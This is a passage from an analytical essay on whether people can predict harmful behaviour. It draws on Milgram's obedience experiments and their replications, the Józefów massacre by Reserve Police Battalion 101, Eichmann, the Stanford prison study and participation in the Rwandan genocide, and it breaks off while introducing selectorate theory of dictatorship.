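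Other researchers asked people to predict the voltage at which participants would stop. The highest average prediction that Blass cites is about 277 volts, but the men in Milgram's 1963 experiment went up to 405 volts on average.

So the usual story exaggerates how bad people's intuitions are. Mixon's forecasters were wrong by a factor of less than two, compared with more than 50 for the Yale students. It isn't clear why Mixon's group did so much better, since both groups had heard detailed descriptions of the experiment.

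Mixon also showed that forecasts depend heavily on the wording. None of his forecasters predicted full obedience when he made it clear that the learner was in danger, but 90 percent did when he played down the signs of harm. He concluded that most forecasters imagine a more dangerous situation than the one the volunteers thought they were in. Bierbrauer, for example, had told people that the shocks were "potentially dangerous", but Milgram's experimenter had said they would do no lasting damage. The volunteers also saw that a scientist at Yale didn't look worried when the learner pounded on the wall, which was some evidence that the learner was all right. If Mixon is right, the forecasters may have understood people well enough and only misjudged what the volunteers believed about the danger.

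Lee Ross argued that forecasters commit the fundamental attribution error. They think about what sort of person would electrocute a stranger, and not enough about the experimenter giving the orders. This is compatible with Mixon's explanation, and Mixon's own figures suggest that his can't account for everything. His forecasters had heard Milgram's reassuring wording and still guessed 20 or 30 points too low. The reassurance also covered only lasting injury, not pain. When Milgram asked the volunteers how painful the last few shocks had been, their average answer was 13.42 on a scale where 14 meant extremely painful. V. Lee Hamilton, who reviewed Mixon's book, compared the volunteers to employees who make an unsafe product because they can't believe the company would really endanger its customers.

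Forecasters who relied on the published procedure were also at a disadvantage, because they were predicting a gentler experiment than the one Milgram ran. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) point out in *Meta-Milgram* that recordings show the experimenter often went well beyond the four prods.

### Learning the result

Learning about the experiment seems to improve people's predictions, but mostly their predictions about others. In one survey, 564 Polish adults watched a six-minute presentation of the procedure that left out the results. They then guessed the last switch the average person would press and the last one they would press themselves. Those who had never heard of the experiment guessed 161 volts for the average person and 94 for themselves. The 89 people who had heard of it guessed 203 volts for the average person and 111 for themselves, but their guesses about themselves were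 not significantly different from the other group's.

Two more studies, with 1,617 participants in all, used a version in which people carry out a medical test that kills an animal. Participants who knew about the obedience research again expected more obedience from others than those who didn't, but no more from themselves. In one of the studies, they even predicted that they would stop earlier than the other participants predicted for themselves.

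In 1982, Gail Shelton tested whether knowing about Milgram's experiment changes people's behaviour as well as their forecasts. She had 24 people read a detailed summary of the experiment and answer questions about it, then asked them to play the experimenter in a similar one. They knew that the learner was an actor, but not that the teacher was one too. As the shocks rose, the teacher became anxious and angry, complained of stomach pains and pleaded with them to stop. Still, 22 of the 24 ordered the teacher to continue to 450 volts. Blass concludes that they could not see the parallel between the teacher's obedience to them and their own obedience to Shelton. They may also have thought the procedure was acceptable because they had just read about it in a famous study.

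A man who took part in a similar experiment at the University of Minnesota in 1967 wrote to Milgram 15 years later to thank him. He said he had learned that he could more easily recognise and avoid situations ruled by authority, such as the military, than defy authority once he was in them. That may be the most useful lesson of the experiment, and it fits Doris's advice to choose one's situations carefully.

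### How much the situation mattered

The 1963 experiment was one of 23 versions that Milgram ran. Haslam and colleagues combined the 21 in which going to 450 volts meant obeying the experimenter. Of the 740 volunteers in these versions, 323 (43.6 percent) went that far, so most people refused at some point.

| What happened in this version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| The volunteer reads the words and someone else presses the switches | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
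| The learner pounds on the wall (the 1963 experiment) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| The learner screams in the next room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| The learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| The volunteer holds the learner's hand to a shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| The experimenter leaves and gives a phone number | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to go on | 4 of 20 (20%) |
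| The learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| The volunteer chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

Most of these differences go in the expected direction. People are less willing to hurt someone they can see, someone they know, or someone whom others have refused to hurt. They are more willing to take part if another person presses the switch. A forecaster whose guess was far from the 65 percent obedience rate might still have put many of these versions in roughly the right order.

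Haslam and colleagues classified the versions of Milgram's experiment by 14 features and found that eight of the features independently affected obedience. Clear instructions to raise the voltage had the largest effect. Together, the learner's closeness and his relationship with the teacher mattered about as much as the experimenter's conduct. The prestige of the setting made no significant difference, although textbooks often say that it does. However, seven of the features occurred in only one version each, so the analysis can't separate their effects from those of anything else unusual about those versions.

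Differences in obedience between two versions of the experiment can easily mislead. Milgram ran one version twice, changing only the actors, and obedience fell from 26 of 40 participants to 20 of 40. When he moved the same procedure from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport, 19 of 40 obeyed. New actors, or chance, had already produced nearly as large a drop as the one textbooks attribute to the loss of Yale's prestige.

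### Later repeats

Blass collected 14 experiments in which other researchers repeated Milgram's standard versions. Full obedience ranged from 28 percent in an Australian experiment to 91 percent among 57 American women. He found no trend in obedience between 1963 and 1985, which counts against the idea that Milgram's subjects obeyed only because people were more deferential at the time. Men and women obeyed at similar rates in nine of the ten comparisons he found, including Milgram's own. The wide range limits what anyone can predict, though. Someone who used Milgram's 65 percent to predict the Australian result would have been wrong by 37 points.

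Ethics boards no longer allow the full procedure, so in 2009 Jerry Burger used a shorter one that stops at the tenth switch, 150 volts. In most of Milgram's versions, the learner first demands to be let out at that point. In Burger's basic version, 70 percent of participants were ready to continue past 150 volts. In the version of Milgram's that he copied, 33 of 40 volunteers (82.5 percent) went past it, and 26 of those 33 went to the end, so going past 150 volts was a fairly good sign that a person would finish.

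Polish psychologists reported in 2017 that 90 percent of 80 participants pressed the tenth switch. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reported the same rate in one group of 40. In another group, participants first spent eight minutes helping the learner memorise the answers, and 77.5 percent pressed it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the experimenter had to prod the second group significantly more often. The experimenter had told everyone at least three times that they could leave and keep their money. To reduce stress, the researchers had removed the learner's demand to be let out, so these rates probably overstate how many people would ignore such a demand.

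Still, Poles in the survey who didn't know the experiment said they would stop at 94 volts on average. When other Poles took part in it, about nine in ten went to 150 volts.

In a further replication, people were just as ready to follow harmful orders from a woman as from a man (Petrova, 2026, *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication*).

### Did the volunteers believe in the shocks?

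Milgram's results would need little explanation if the volunteers had known the shocks were fake. He wrote that, with few exceptions, they believed the shocks were real. Other researchers who have since listened to his recordings and read his unpublished notes disagree. Gina Perry and three colleagues reanalysed his unpublished test of the volunteers' belief. According to PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims*, they concluded that some volunteers believed the scenario, others didn't, and both groups acted accordingly. In the recordings, most of the obedient volunteers said they had continued because they thought the learner was not being harmed. The British Psychological Society's digest described similar findings in Jarrett (2017), *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous*.

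Some of this evidence shows less than it seems to. A man who thought the shocks were real but not dangerous was still hurting someone who wanted him to stop, so he did something wrong, unlike a man who thought they were fake. People who have just done something shameful also have an obvious reason to say they never thought it was serious.

The strongest reply is the volunteers' distress, because people seldom tremble and groan over shocks they believe are fake. Researchers have also run versions with real victims. Charles Sheridan and Richard King had students give real shocks to a puppy, which they could see jump and hear yelp. All of the women and 54 percent of the men went to the end. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) reports on about 800 volunteers who were ordered to give another person real, mildly painful shocks, with no deception. Only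 27 disobeyed, 21 of them out of concern for the victim. Giving a mild shock is a much smaller demand than giving 450 volts, so this study tells us little about how far people would go, but it does show that people will obey orders to hurt someone even when they know the pain is real.

If 16 of Milgram's 40 men didn't believe the shocks were real, and all 16 obeyed, then 10 of the other 24 (42 percent) obeyed while believing that they were hurting someone. Widespread disbelief could make Milgram's result much less alarming, but the students' forecast could be right about the men who believed in the shocks only if nearly every obedient man was a disbeliever.

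### Why they went on

Milgram considered several explanations before settling on one in his 1974 book, according to *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication of the Milgram obedience study*. He thought that people who accept an authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible for what they do.

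His own data fit this only loosely. When he asked the volunteers to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the experimenter, the learner and themselves, obedient men gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves. Critics also point out that the experimenter's first three prods, which sound like requests, usually worked, while the last, a plain order, always failed. That seems odd if people were in a state of submission. But the experimenter used the last prod only on men who had just resisted the other three. These were the most defiant volunteers, and perhaps no wording would have worked on them.

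Caspar's experiments offer some support for a weaker version of Milgram's idea. When people gave real shocks under orders, they felt less responsible and less guilty, and had less empathy for the victim's pain, than when they chose freely. This would help explain the bad forecasts, because someone who imagines shocking a stranger imagines the guilt of having decided to do it, which may be stronger than the guilt people feel under orders.

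The main rival theory is engaged followership, developed by Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam who co-wrote *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher. It holds that people harm others on request because they identify with the authority's cause. *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (Haslam and Reicher, 2012) argues that tyranny depends on people who identify with authorities that present vicious acts as virtuous. On this view, Milgram's volunteers thought they were helping science and put up with their own distress for its sake.

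To test the theory, Reicher, Haslam and Joanne Smith described the versions of Milgram's experiment to 32 social psychologists and to 96 first-year students who had not yet learned about it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Social Identification, Not Obedience, Might Motivate Unspeakable Acts*. Both groups rated how much each version would make a volunteer identify with the experimenter or the learner. The versions rated higher for identification with the experimenter had produced more obedience. This is also modest evidence that people who have never heard of Milgram can tell which situations are dangerous.

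Grzyb and Dolinski object that, in one of the versions of Milgram's experiment that produced the most obedience, the expert raters thought volunteers would identify more with the learner than with the experimenter. They add that people obeyed just as much when the researchers presented the task as commercial market research, which is not a noble cause. Supporters can cite work by Megan Birney and colleagues, described in PsyPost's *New psychology research adds another twist to Stanley Milgram's famous obedience findings*, on how people's view of the science affects their willingness to continue.

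The most direct test so far went against the theory. In *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, Le and Caspar measured how strongly people identified with the experimenter who ordered them to give real shocks. Those who identified with her more were no more likely to obey. Disobedience was related to how responsible people felt and how much they valued authority. But the shocks were mild, so people may have had little need for a cause to justify giving them.

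Another explanation is embarrassment. Milgram noticed that volunteers dreaded seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they openly refused to go on. Nestar Russell and Raphaël Künstler have divided his versions of the experiment by whether stopping required a confrontation. An average of about 55 percent of volunteers went to the end in the versions where it did, compared with 11 percent where it didn't. The small steps between switches probably made the confrontation harder to begin, because a volunteer who had just pressed the 285-volt switch had only a few seconds to find a reason why 300 was different.

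The newest evidence is David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's study "From legitimate to illegitimate violence", which uses 136 of the original recordings. Petrova (2026) describes it in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*. For each shock, the teacher was supposed to read a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. None of the obedient volunteers completed every step correctly throughout the session. On average, they skipped or spoiled a step in 48.4 percent of their shock sequences, compared with 30.6 percent for the volunteers who eventually refused. Most often, they read the next question while the learner was still screaming and could not hear it. The experimenter rarely corrected them.

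This doesn't fit either of the main theories well. Someone devoted to science should want the learner to hear the question, and someone dutifully obeying authority should follow the instructions. The obedient men sound more like people who wanted it to be over. Kaposi and Sumeghy think the experimenter's silence created a coercive situation in which the volunteers were no longer really free to choose. In his own article, *‘Please continue’*, Kaposi suggests that the volunteers may have kept hurting the learner because they didn't notice that the experimenter was harming them too. The recordings can't settle why the volunteers continued, because they contain only what people said and did.

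The gap between the two groups may also arise from when people left. Volunteers broke few rules early on, while the learner was quiet, and many more once he began to protest. Those who refused left before most of the sequences in which rule-breaking was common. Suppose everyone breaks a rule in 20 percent of the first ten sequences and 60 percent of the rest. A man who completes all 30 will average 47 percent, and a man who quits after 14 will average 31 percent, although they behaved identically through the first 14. So the figures don't show that defiant people were more careful.

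More than one of these explanations may be right. Milgram's volunteers gave many different reasons in interviews after the experiment, and one man might have trusted Yale while another hated to make a scene.

### What the forecasts were wrong about

Milgram's result is weak evidence that most people lack the sympathy we assume they have. The volunteers were miserable, and when Milgram let them choose the voltage, only 1 in 40 went to the top. That is 2.5 percent, close to the 1.2 percent that the Yale students predicted. The students seem to have estimated well how many people would want to go that far, but Milgram had asked them how many would do it when told to.

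People's forecasts of their own behaviour support the same conclusion. When the woman with the keys misjudges her neighbour, the reason may be that his mind differs from hers, but that can't explain why people misjudge themselves. The Poles who expected to stop at 94 volts were predicting what they themselves would do, and as a group they were still far off. They lacked an accurate idea of how it feels to sit at the machine with a professor a few feet away. The Milgram result is therefore strong evidence against the ordinary forecast but only weak evidence against the belief that people are much alike.

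Character seems to matter slightly, because 14 of the 40 men refused in the same room and under the same pressure. Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times* criticises how rarely the public hears about such people, and gives the example of Jan Rensaleer, who stopped at 255 volts in another version. When the experimenter assured him that there was no permanent damage, Rensaleer answered that he was an electrical engineer and had felt such shocks himself. He may have been braver than the others, but he also had knowledge they lacked. In a French version staged as a television game show, Laurent Bègue and colleagues found that more agreeable and conscientious people gave stronger shocks, although most of us value those traits.

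Suppose a man with a clipboard and a gas company badge tells the woman's neighbour to unlock her house so that he can check for a leak. The man is polite, in a hurry, and has an answer to every question. The neighbour would never rob her, and he may feel uneasy, but he will quite possibly open the door. If she has read about Milgram, she may well expect that of him. She will probably also believe, without good reason, that she would have insisted on ringing the gas company first.

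## Were atrocities by ordinary people foreseeable?

Milgram's volunteers could tell themselves that a Yale scientist would not let the learner come to real harm, but the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 had no such excuse. On 13 July 1942 they shot about 1,500 Jews at close range in a forest outside the Polish village of Józefów, after their commander told them they could decline. Anyone who claims to understand people should have been able to guess roughly how many would decline.

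### The offer at Józefów

In *One Day in Jozefow*, the historian Christopher Browning (1991) reconstructed the day from the interrogations of 210 former members of the battalion. He describes a unit of about 500 men, most of them from Hamburg, one of the least Nazified cities in Germany. Their average age was 39, and the army considered them too old for the front. More than 60 percent were working class, many of them dockers or truck drivers, and about a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party. They had grown up before Hitler came to power, so they had known moral standards other than his.

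Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, was a 53-year-old career policeman whom the men called "Papa Trapp". He gave them their orders at dawn with tears in his eyes. They were to round up the village's 1,800 Jews, send the young men to a labour camp, and shoot the women, the children and the old. He told them it might help to remember that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany. Then he said that any of the older men who did not feel up to the task could step out. One man stepped out, and his captain berated him until Trapp told the captain to be quiet. Ten or twelve others followed, so about one man in forty stepped out.

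More men dropped out during the day. Some asked a sergeant for other duties, and others stayed near the trucks and tried to look busy. One man shot an old woman and could not go on. Another stopped when he found that he was shooting a mother from Kassel and her daughter, who were German like him. But when a sergeant repeated the offer to his own men, nobody accepted. Most of the battalion kept shooting until they finished at dusk. In *Ordinary Men* (1992, excerpted in *The Montréal Review* in 2024), Browning estimates that perhaps 10 percent of the men, and certainly no more than 20 percent, did not become killers.

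Over the following months the battalion emptied ghettos, forced Jews onto trains to the Treblinka death camp, and hunted down those who had fled to the forests. The men found this easier than Józefów. Browning thinks the first massacre had hardened them, and heavy drinking helped. They also did less of the violence themselves, because auxiliaries recruited from prisoner-of-war camps did most of the beating and shooting in the ghettos. Decades later the policemen still spoke of Józefów with horror, but they dismissed the deportations by saying they had only stood in the cordon.

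Those who refused to shoot lost little. One lieutenant, who owned a lumber business, told his superiors the night before that he could not take part in shooting unarmed women and children. Trapp protected him, and he was later transferred home and promoted. Another man was given extra guard duty and no promotion, and his officers considered him "no man". One officer did assign a reluctant policeman to a firing squad out of spite. But men could still choose not to shoot after Józefów, as Browning explains in Psychiatry Podcast's *Ordinary Men Transcript*.

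This makes the massacre harder to explain than Milgram's result, because his volunteers almost never chose the highest voltage when he let them decide. The policemen also had a choice, and at least four in five killed. One difference is that each of Milgram's volunteers usually sat alone with the experimenter, while a policeman who opted out did so in front of the men he lived with and left the shooting to them.

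### Conformity or hatred

Browning puts most weight on that pressure from comrades, together with careerism and an unthinking acceptance of the politics of the day. One policeman said he had not wanted the others to think him a coward, and another admitted that he had been cowardly. Two of the men who refused said they had businesses at home and did not need to get ahead in the police.

In *Hitler's Willing Executioners*, Daniel Goldhagen drew a very different conclusion from much the same testimony. He argued that most Germans had long believed the Jews to be a deadly enemy, and that the policemen killed because they thought it was right. Goldhagen and Browning debated this in Washington in April 1996, and the Holocaust museum there published their remarks as *The "Willing Executioners"/"Ordinary Men" Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996).

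Goldhagen pointed out that no German is known to have been seriously punished for refusing to kill Jews, and that officers in at least nine police battalions had told their men they did not have to. Yet so many men volunteered that the officers turned some away. The men photographed the killings and ordered copies as souvenirs. His most striking case is a death march from the Helmbrechts camp in the last weeks of the war. An adjutant of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, ordered the guards to stop killing Jews and to treat the prisoners well. The guards still killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women, but none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish prisoners. Obedience can't explain killings that defied an order, nor can pressure from comrades explain why the guards killed only Jewish prisoners.

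Browning agreed that many men killed willingly and that antisemitism mattered, but he denied that antisemitism was enough to explain the killing. He described how some of the same policemen, on their way to the cinema, heard that Poles had shot a German. They went to the village of Niezdów, killed twelve to fifteen elderly Poles, most of them women, burned the houses, and returned to the cinema. German soldiers also massacred Greek villagers and Italian prisoners of war, though Germans had no long tradition of hating either group.

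Browning also had something close to a controlled experiment, because the battalion included fourteen young men from Luxembourg who had not grown up with German antisemitism. A German witness remembered them as present at every action. Two of the Luxembourgers later published memoirs that listed every small act of resistance they could think of, and neither claimed to have refused to shoot Jews. Browning infers from this silence that they behaved like everybody else. That is a reasonable guess, but it depends on one witness and on omissions in two memoirs. In 1991 he had been more careful about interpreting the policemen's near-total silence about antisemitism. He decided it could mean either that antisemitism had not moved them or that it had moved them too much to discuss.

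Their testimony is weak on this point. Prosecutors in Hamburg began to investigate the battalion only in 1962 and put fourteen men on trial in 1967, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. The witnesses were recalling events from twenty years earlier, and each had good reason to make himself look reluctant. Racial hatred was also one of the motives that could make a killing count as murder under German law, so admitting to it helped the prosecution.

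Goldhagen rejected any statement that favoured the speaker unless other evidence supported it. Browning replied that this rule settles the question in advance, because it throws out most signs of reluctance and keeps every sign of zeal. It would exclude, for example, one man's account of missing his fourth victim on purpose, running into the woods and vomiting. He had first told the investigators that he remembered almost nothing, but came back uninvited two days later to unburden his conscience.

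The best evidence may come from Oswald Rufeisen, a Jew who passed as a Pole and had no reason to flatter the police. He worked for eight months as an interpreter at a German police post in Mir, in what is now Belarus. Three of the thirteen policemen there always stayed away from the killing of Jews, and nobody seemed to mind. The second in command was a sadist. Rufeisen had the impression that the men in general considered the massacres unclean and preferred not to discuss them, while they treated fighting partisans as ordinary soldiering. The sample is tiny, but the share who refused is close to Browning's upper estimate.

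Nobody can settle the argument from the battalion alone, since nearly all its members had both the same upbringing and the same comrades. Both factors probably mattered, to different degrees in different men. If Browning is mostly right, a forecaster who understood group pressure could have predicted much of what the men did without knowing anything about Germany. If Goldhagen is mostly right, the forecaster would most have needed to know what these men believed about Jews, which introspection would not reveal.

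### Eichmann in court, and students as guards

The philosopher Hannah Arendt had trouble with similar testimony when she reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) she described a shallow careerist who talked in clichés and seemed never to have thought about what he was doing. She called this "the banality of evil". Luft (2015) notes in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of Action at the Micro Level of Genocide* that research explaining genocide by obedience grew largely out of the work of Arendt and Milgram.

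Later historians used archival evidence to give a different picture of Eichmann. In his 2004 biography, David Cesarani showed how Eichmann grew into a committed organiser of genocide, and criticised Arendt for missing much of his testimony. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), Bettina Stangneth used the papers and recordings he left in Argentina, where he talked at length with Nazi sympathisers in 1957. He told them he would have been satisfied if the Germans had killed all 10.3 million Jews on their list. Stangneth concluded that he was playing the part of a dull official at his trial. He may have been performing in Argentina too, to impress his audience, but those conversations are hard to reconcile with the idea that he had no convictions.

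Arendt's idea could still be true of many lesser officials. But she seems to have misread Eichmann, even though she was a very perceptive writer and saw him in person. He was on trial for his life and knew what impression he wanted to make.

The Stanford prison study has misled people in another way. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly divided 24 young men into guards and prisoners in a university basement, as the University of Melbourne's *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed* recounts. The guards were tormenting the prisoners by the second day, and Zimbardo ended the experiment on the sixth. For decades teachers used the study to teach that anyone given a uniform and some power will turn cruel.

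The experimenters in the Stanford Prison Experiment encouraged the guards to take on their roles and "act tough", according to *Rethinking the nature of cruelty* (2019), which draws on the study's archive. In-Mind's *Doing ill for 'the greater good'* reports that an 18-minute recording survives of a meeting between David Jaffe, who played the warden, and John Mark, a reluctant guard. Le Texier (2019), in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, also went through the archive, interviewed 15 of the participants, and concluded that the study had little scientific merit. Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment* concludes that the role alone did not make anyone cruel.

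Scholars of genocide still cite the study to support the view that killers are ordinary people, but even in the original account, only about a third of the guards became increasingly aggressive. Someone who took the usual lesson from the study would expect cruelty wherever guards have uniforms and prisoners, and would pay too little attention to whether anyone in charge was asking the guards to be cruel.

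### Rwanda in 1994

Most of the killers in Rwanda were farmers, unlike those at Józefów, whom the state had already put in uniform. After the country's president was assassinated on 6 April 1994, extremists from the Hutu majority took over the government and set out to exterminate the Tutsi minority. At least 500,000 people died in about a hundred days, many of them killed by people from their own area.

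For years nobody knew how many Hutu had taken part in the Rwandan genocide. Some Rwandan officials said three million, which would have been every Hutu adult in the country, while one low estimate was 25,000. *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?* (Straus, 2004) sets out a more careful estimate. The political scientist Scott Straus counted as a perpetrator anyone who joined an attack meant to kill or seriously injure a civilian, whether or not that person struck a blow. He interviewed 210 prisoners in 15 prisons, chosen at random where possible from those who had confessed and been sentenced, because they had less reason to lie than men still awaiting trial. He asked them how many people had been in their group, which they had little motive to distort.

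The average attack included 22 people from each cellule, the smallest unit of local government. Straus estimated that the genocide had reached 5,852 of these units, which gives

22 × 5,852 = 128,744 people.

Groups changed from day to day, so Straus raised the figure to 30 to 35 people per cellule for the whole period. He then added 10,000 soldiers and militiamen and made a small reduction for areas with few attacks. This gave an estimate of 175,000 to 210,000 perpetrators, or 14 to 17 percent of Hutu men aged 18 to 54. Straus admits that several of these steps are educated guesses. The prisoners in his sample also under-represent the worst killers, many of whom had died or fled.

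The prisoners had killed an average of 0.7 people each, by their own account. In Straus's illustration, which uses round numbers, 180,000 ordinary participants killing at that rate would have accounted for about a quarter of 500,000 deaths. The remaining 20,000 perpetrators, mostly soldiers, militiamen and zealots, would then have killed nearly 19 people each. The prisoners may have understated their own part, but a small minority probably did most of the killing.

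Omar McDoom, who interviewed several hundred Rwandans, arrived at somewhat higher estimates. *Who killed in Rwanda's genocide?* (McDoom, 2013) estimates that one in five Hutu men committed an act of violence. LSE's *Social networks and close quarters* (2021) gives his later estimate as one in four, which also includes those who organised the violence. His definitions differ from Straus's, so the estimates are closer than they look. By any of these estimates, at least three quarters of Hutu men did not take part.

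To find out who took part, McDoom mapped the homes of all 3,426 people who had lived in Tare, a rural community in the south-west. Of its 853 Hutu men and boys aged 15 or over, 188 were suspects, and local courts convicted 91. Men between 25 and 44 were the most likely to join in the killing, and heads of households had at least six times the odds of other men their age.

A man was also more likely to be a convicted killer if he lived near or with other convicted killers. His odds rose by about 4 percent for each extra percentage point of convicted killers among the people living within 100 metres, and by more than 20 percent for each extra point within his own household. Having Tutsi neighbours made no clear difference. *It's Who You Know* (McDoom 2011), an earlier study of one community, found that participants in the violence had more social ties than other people, and that family ties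 to other participants predicted participation better than ties of friendship, work, religion or politics did.

The killing seems to have spread from person to person. The maps can't prove this, because neighbours are often related and alike in other ways. Rwandan sons usually build on land their fathers give them, so a cluster of killers may be brothers with the same grudges. The killers' own explanations fit this pattern, though they had a strong motive to shift the blame. In Straus's interviews, they most often said that other Hutu had pressured them, and next most often cited orders from the authorities.

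### Who refused, and who rescued

Refusing was far more dangerous in Rwanda than in the police battalion, since the attackers also killed Hutu who would not join them. Some people refused anyway, though many did so inconsistently. Luft studied interviews with 31 Hutu and found that the same person might kill on one day, stay away on another and hide a Tutsi on a third. She argues that sorting people into perpetrators, bystanders and rescuers conceals these changes in behavior.

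People with money could refuse more easily, and those without it were more likely to feel that they had to kill. Some people with close Tutsi friends or relatives saved them, though less readily if other killers lived nearby. Lee Ann Fujii, another scholar of the genocide, found that killers were most likely to spare a friend when they were alone. Those who had killed once or twice could still see particular Tutsi as people worth saving, but those who kept killing gradually stopped seeing them that way. In Luft's account, seeing the victims as less than human was often a result of killing them, although many writers treat it as the cause.

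The few policemen who explained why they would not shoot were similar in some ways. They had incomes that did not depend on the police, and the lieutenant added that he had known many Jews through his business. So a forecaster might look for refusers among people who can displease the group without losing much and who know some of the victims well. This would be a weak guide because we have heard from so few refusers, and McDoom's result suggests that living next door to the victims is not enough.

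### Killing because it seems right

In *Virtuous Violence*, the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue that people usually hurt others because they think they ought to. They would say that most of this discussion asks the wrong question when it asks what overcame the killers' consciences. In *Violence is morally motivated to regulate social relationships*, Fiske and Rai (2014) argue that the perpetrator is trying to make a relationship what he believes it should be, for example by punishing a wrong or enforcing obedience.

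If this is right, nearly everyone has these motives. Most people can imagine wanting to protect their children or punish a murderer, but they can't easily imagine wanting to protect their children from a grandmother in a Polish village, or to punish her. Otto Ohlendorf, who commanded a unit that shot tens of thousands of Jews, wrote to his wife after the war that they had been fighting "demons", and asked what else they could have done. Someone who tried to predict his conduct by imagining herself in his place would fail unless she also imagined holding his beliefs. His conduct would then follow from them. Trapp may have been appealing to the same motive when he mentioned the bombs.

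Behavioral Scientist's *Our Enemies Are Human. That's Why We Want To Kill Them* describes some experiments in which people who dehumanised others were more willing to harm them for gain, but not for moral reasons. This makes sense because someone who wants to punish a victim has to see that person as able to suffer and deserving of it.

The theory fits Goldhagen's killers much better than Browning's. Trapp wept and complained about his orders, and his men came back from the forest unable to eat. The police at Mir thought the massacres were dirty. Fiske and Rai could answer that these men felt a duty to their comrades, and that this is also a moral motive. But then it is hard to think of a motive that would count against the theory. In the Times Higher Education review, even a bank robber who fires his gun is described as defending his standing among his peers or getting even with his rivals.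 People also tend to justify terrible acts afterwards, and an interviewer who hears the justification years later can't easily tell whether it came before the act. McDoom divides the Rwandan killers roughly into extremists, opportunists and conformists. The theory describes the extremists well, but a man who joined an attack to take a neighbour's cattle probably knew he was stealing.

### What a forecaster could have known

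Milgram asked psychiatrists to predict how his volunteers would behave, but nobody asked psychiatrists in advance how many policemen would shoot or how many farmers would join a massacre. We can still test some rules of thumb against Rwanda, which had about 1.25 million Hutu men aged 18 to 54, going by Straus's percentages. Someone who thought that only psychopaths could do such things, and that they make up 1.2 percent of the population, would have predicted about 15,000 killers, less than a tenth of Straus's figure. Someone who had studied Battalion 101 and expected four men in five to kill would have predicted a million, about five times too many.

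The second forecaster went wrong partly by treating all Hutu men as if they had received a direct order, as every man in Trapp's battalion had. In Rwanda, whether a man took part depended a good deal on whether the organisers reached him, who lived near him, and how soon the rebel army arrived. Nobody could have predicted from general facts about people that the commune of Giti, which was under government control, would have no genocide, as Straus reports.

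Psychology also would not have predicted when the killing would start. According to McDoom's *Rwanda's Ordinary Killers* (2005), many Hutu first had to believe that the Tutsi had oppressed them and were fighting to do it again. With that belief already in place, the state had to commit itself to the killing, which gave people a signal and a promise of impunity. Coercion, greed, habit and conformity took over only after that. An E-International Relations review of McDoom's 2021 book quotes him as saying that the killing "only became nationwide after the centre fell to extremists". Some violence began earlier, even where local officials opposed it.

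An observer who knew all this could have made much better predictions. She could have expected most men to obey if the order came from a legitimate authority and their friends were already obeying, while a minority found ways out and another minority enjoyed the killing. She could also have expected the second massacre to be easier than the first. For a unit like Trapp's, she could reasonably have guessed that between 5 and 30 percent would avoid killing, and she would have been right. For a whole country, her range would have been too wide to be of much use, and in either case she could not have predicted what a particular person would do.

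The people of Tare knew each other far better than any outside observer could. Hutu and Tutsi there had been on good terms, and more than a third of the Tutsi were in mixed marriages. A Tutsi woman who left her keys with a Hutu neighbour in March 1994 would have had years of evidence that he was decent. She might also have judged correctly that about four in five of the Hutu men around her would never join in a killing. The attacks began on 19 April and lasted four days, and 136 of the community's 215 Tutsi died.

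## What do people do when nobody can stop them?

The men who killed in Tare answered to organisers and neighbours, and they knew a rebel army was coming. A ruler with unchecked power has no such constraints, because others can't remove, punish or refuse him without consequences they are unwilling to accept. Many rulers who came close to this were cruel, and there are three common explanations. Power may change people for the worse. Cruel people may want power more, or be better at getting it. Or keeping power may require cruelty, whoever holds it.

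Each explanation leads to a different guess about the neighbour who waters the plants. If power changes people, we can't tell much from his kindness today about how he would behave as a dictator. If cruel people seek power, he might make a fairly mild dictator, but he is unlikely to become one. If staying in power requires cruelty, he would have to be cruel or somebody would soon replace him.

### What a ruler has to do to stay

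The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith developed the last of these ideas into selectorate theory, and explained it for general readers in *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011). They start from the fact that every ruler needs people to command the troops, collect the taxes and run the police. The backers he can't do without are his winning coalition, and the larger pool from which he could choose them is the selectorate.

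A ruler's backers can always desert to a rival who promises them more, but the rival may replace them with others from the pool once he wins, so they have to discount his promise. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion a year and needs 100 backers from a pool of 10,000. A rival could promise to share out the whole billion, or $10 million per backer. If a deserter has only a 1 in 100 chance of keeping a place under the rival, that promise is worth $100,000 to him. The ruler can therefore keep all 100 backers loyal for a little over $10 million and do what he likes with the nearly $990 million left.

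Now suppose he needs 5,000 backers from the same pool. The rival can promise only $200,000 each, but a deserter has an even chance of keeping his place, so the promise is again worth $100,000. This time the ruler has to pay 5,000 people, which costs $500 million. In this simplified version,

share of revenue the ruler must spend on loyalty = size of coalition ÷ size of selectorate.

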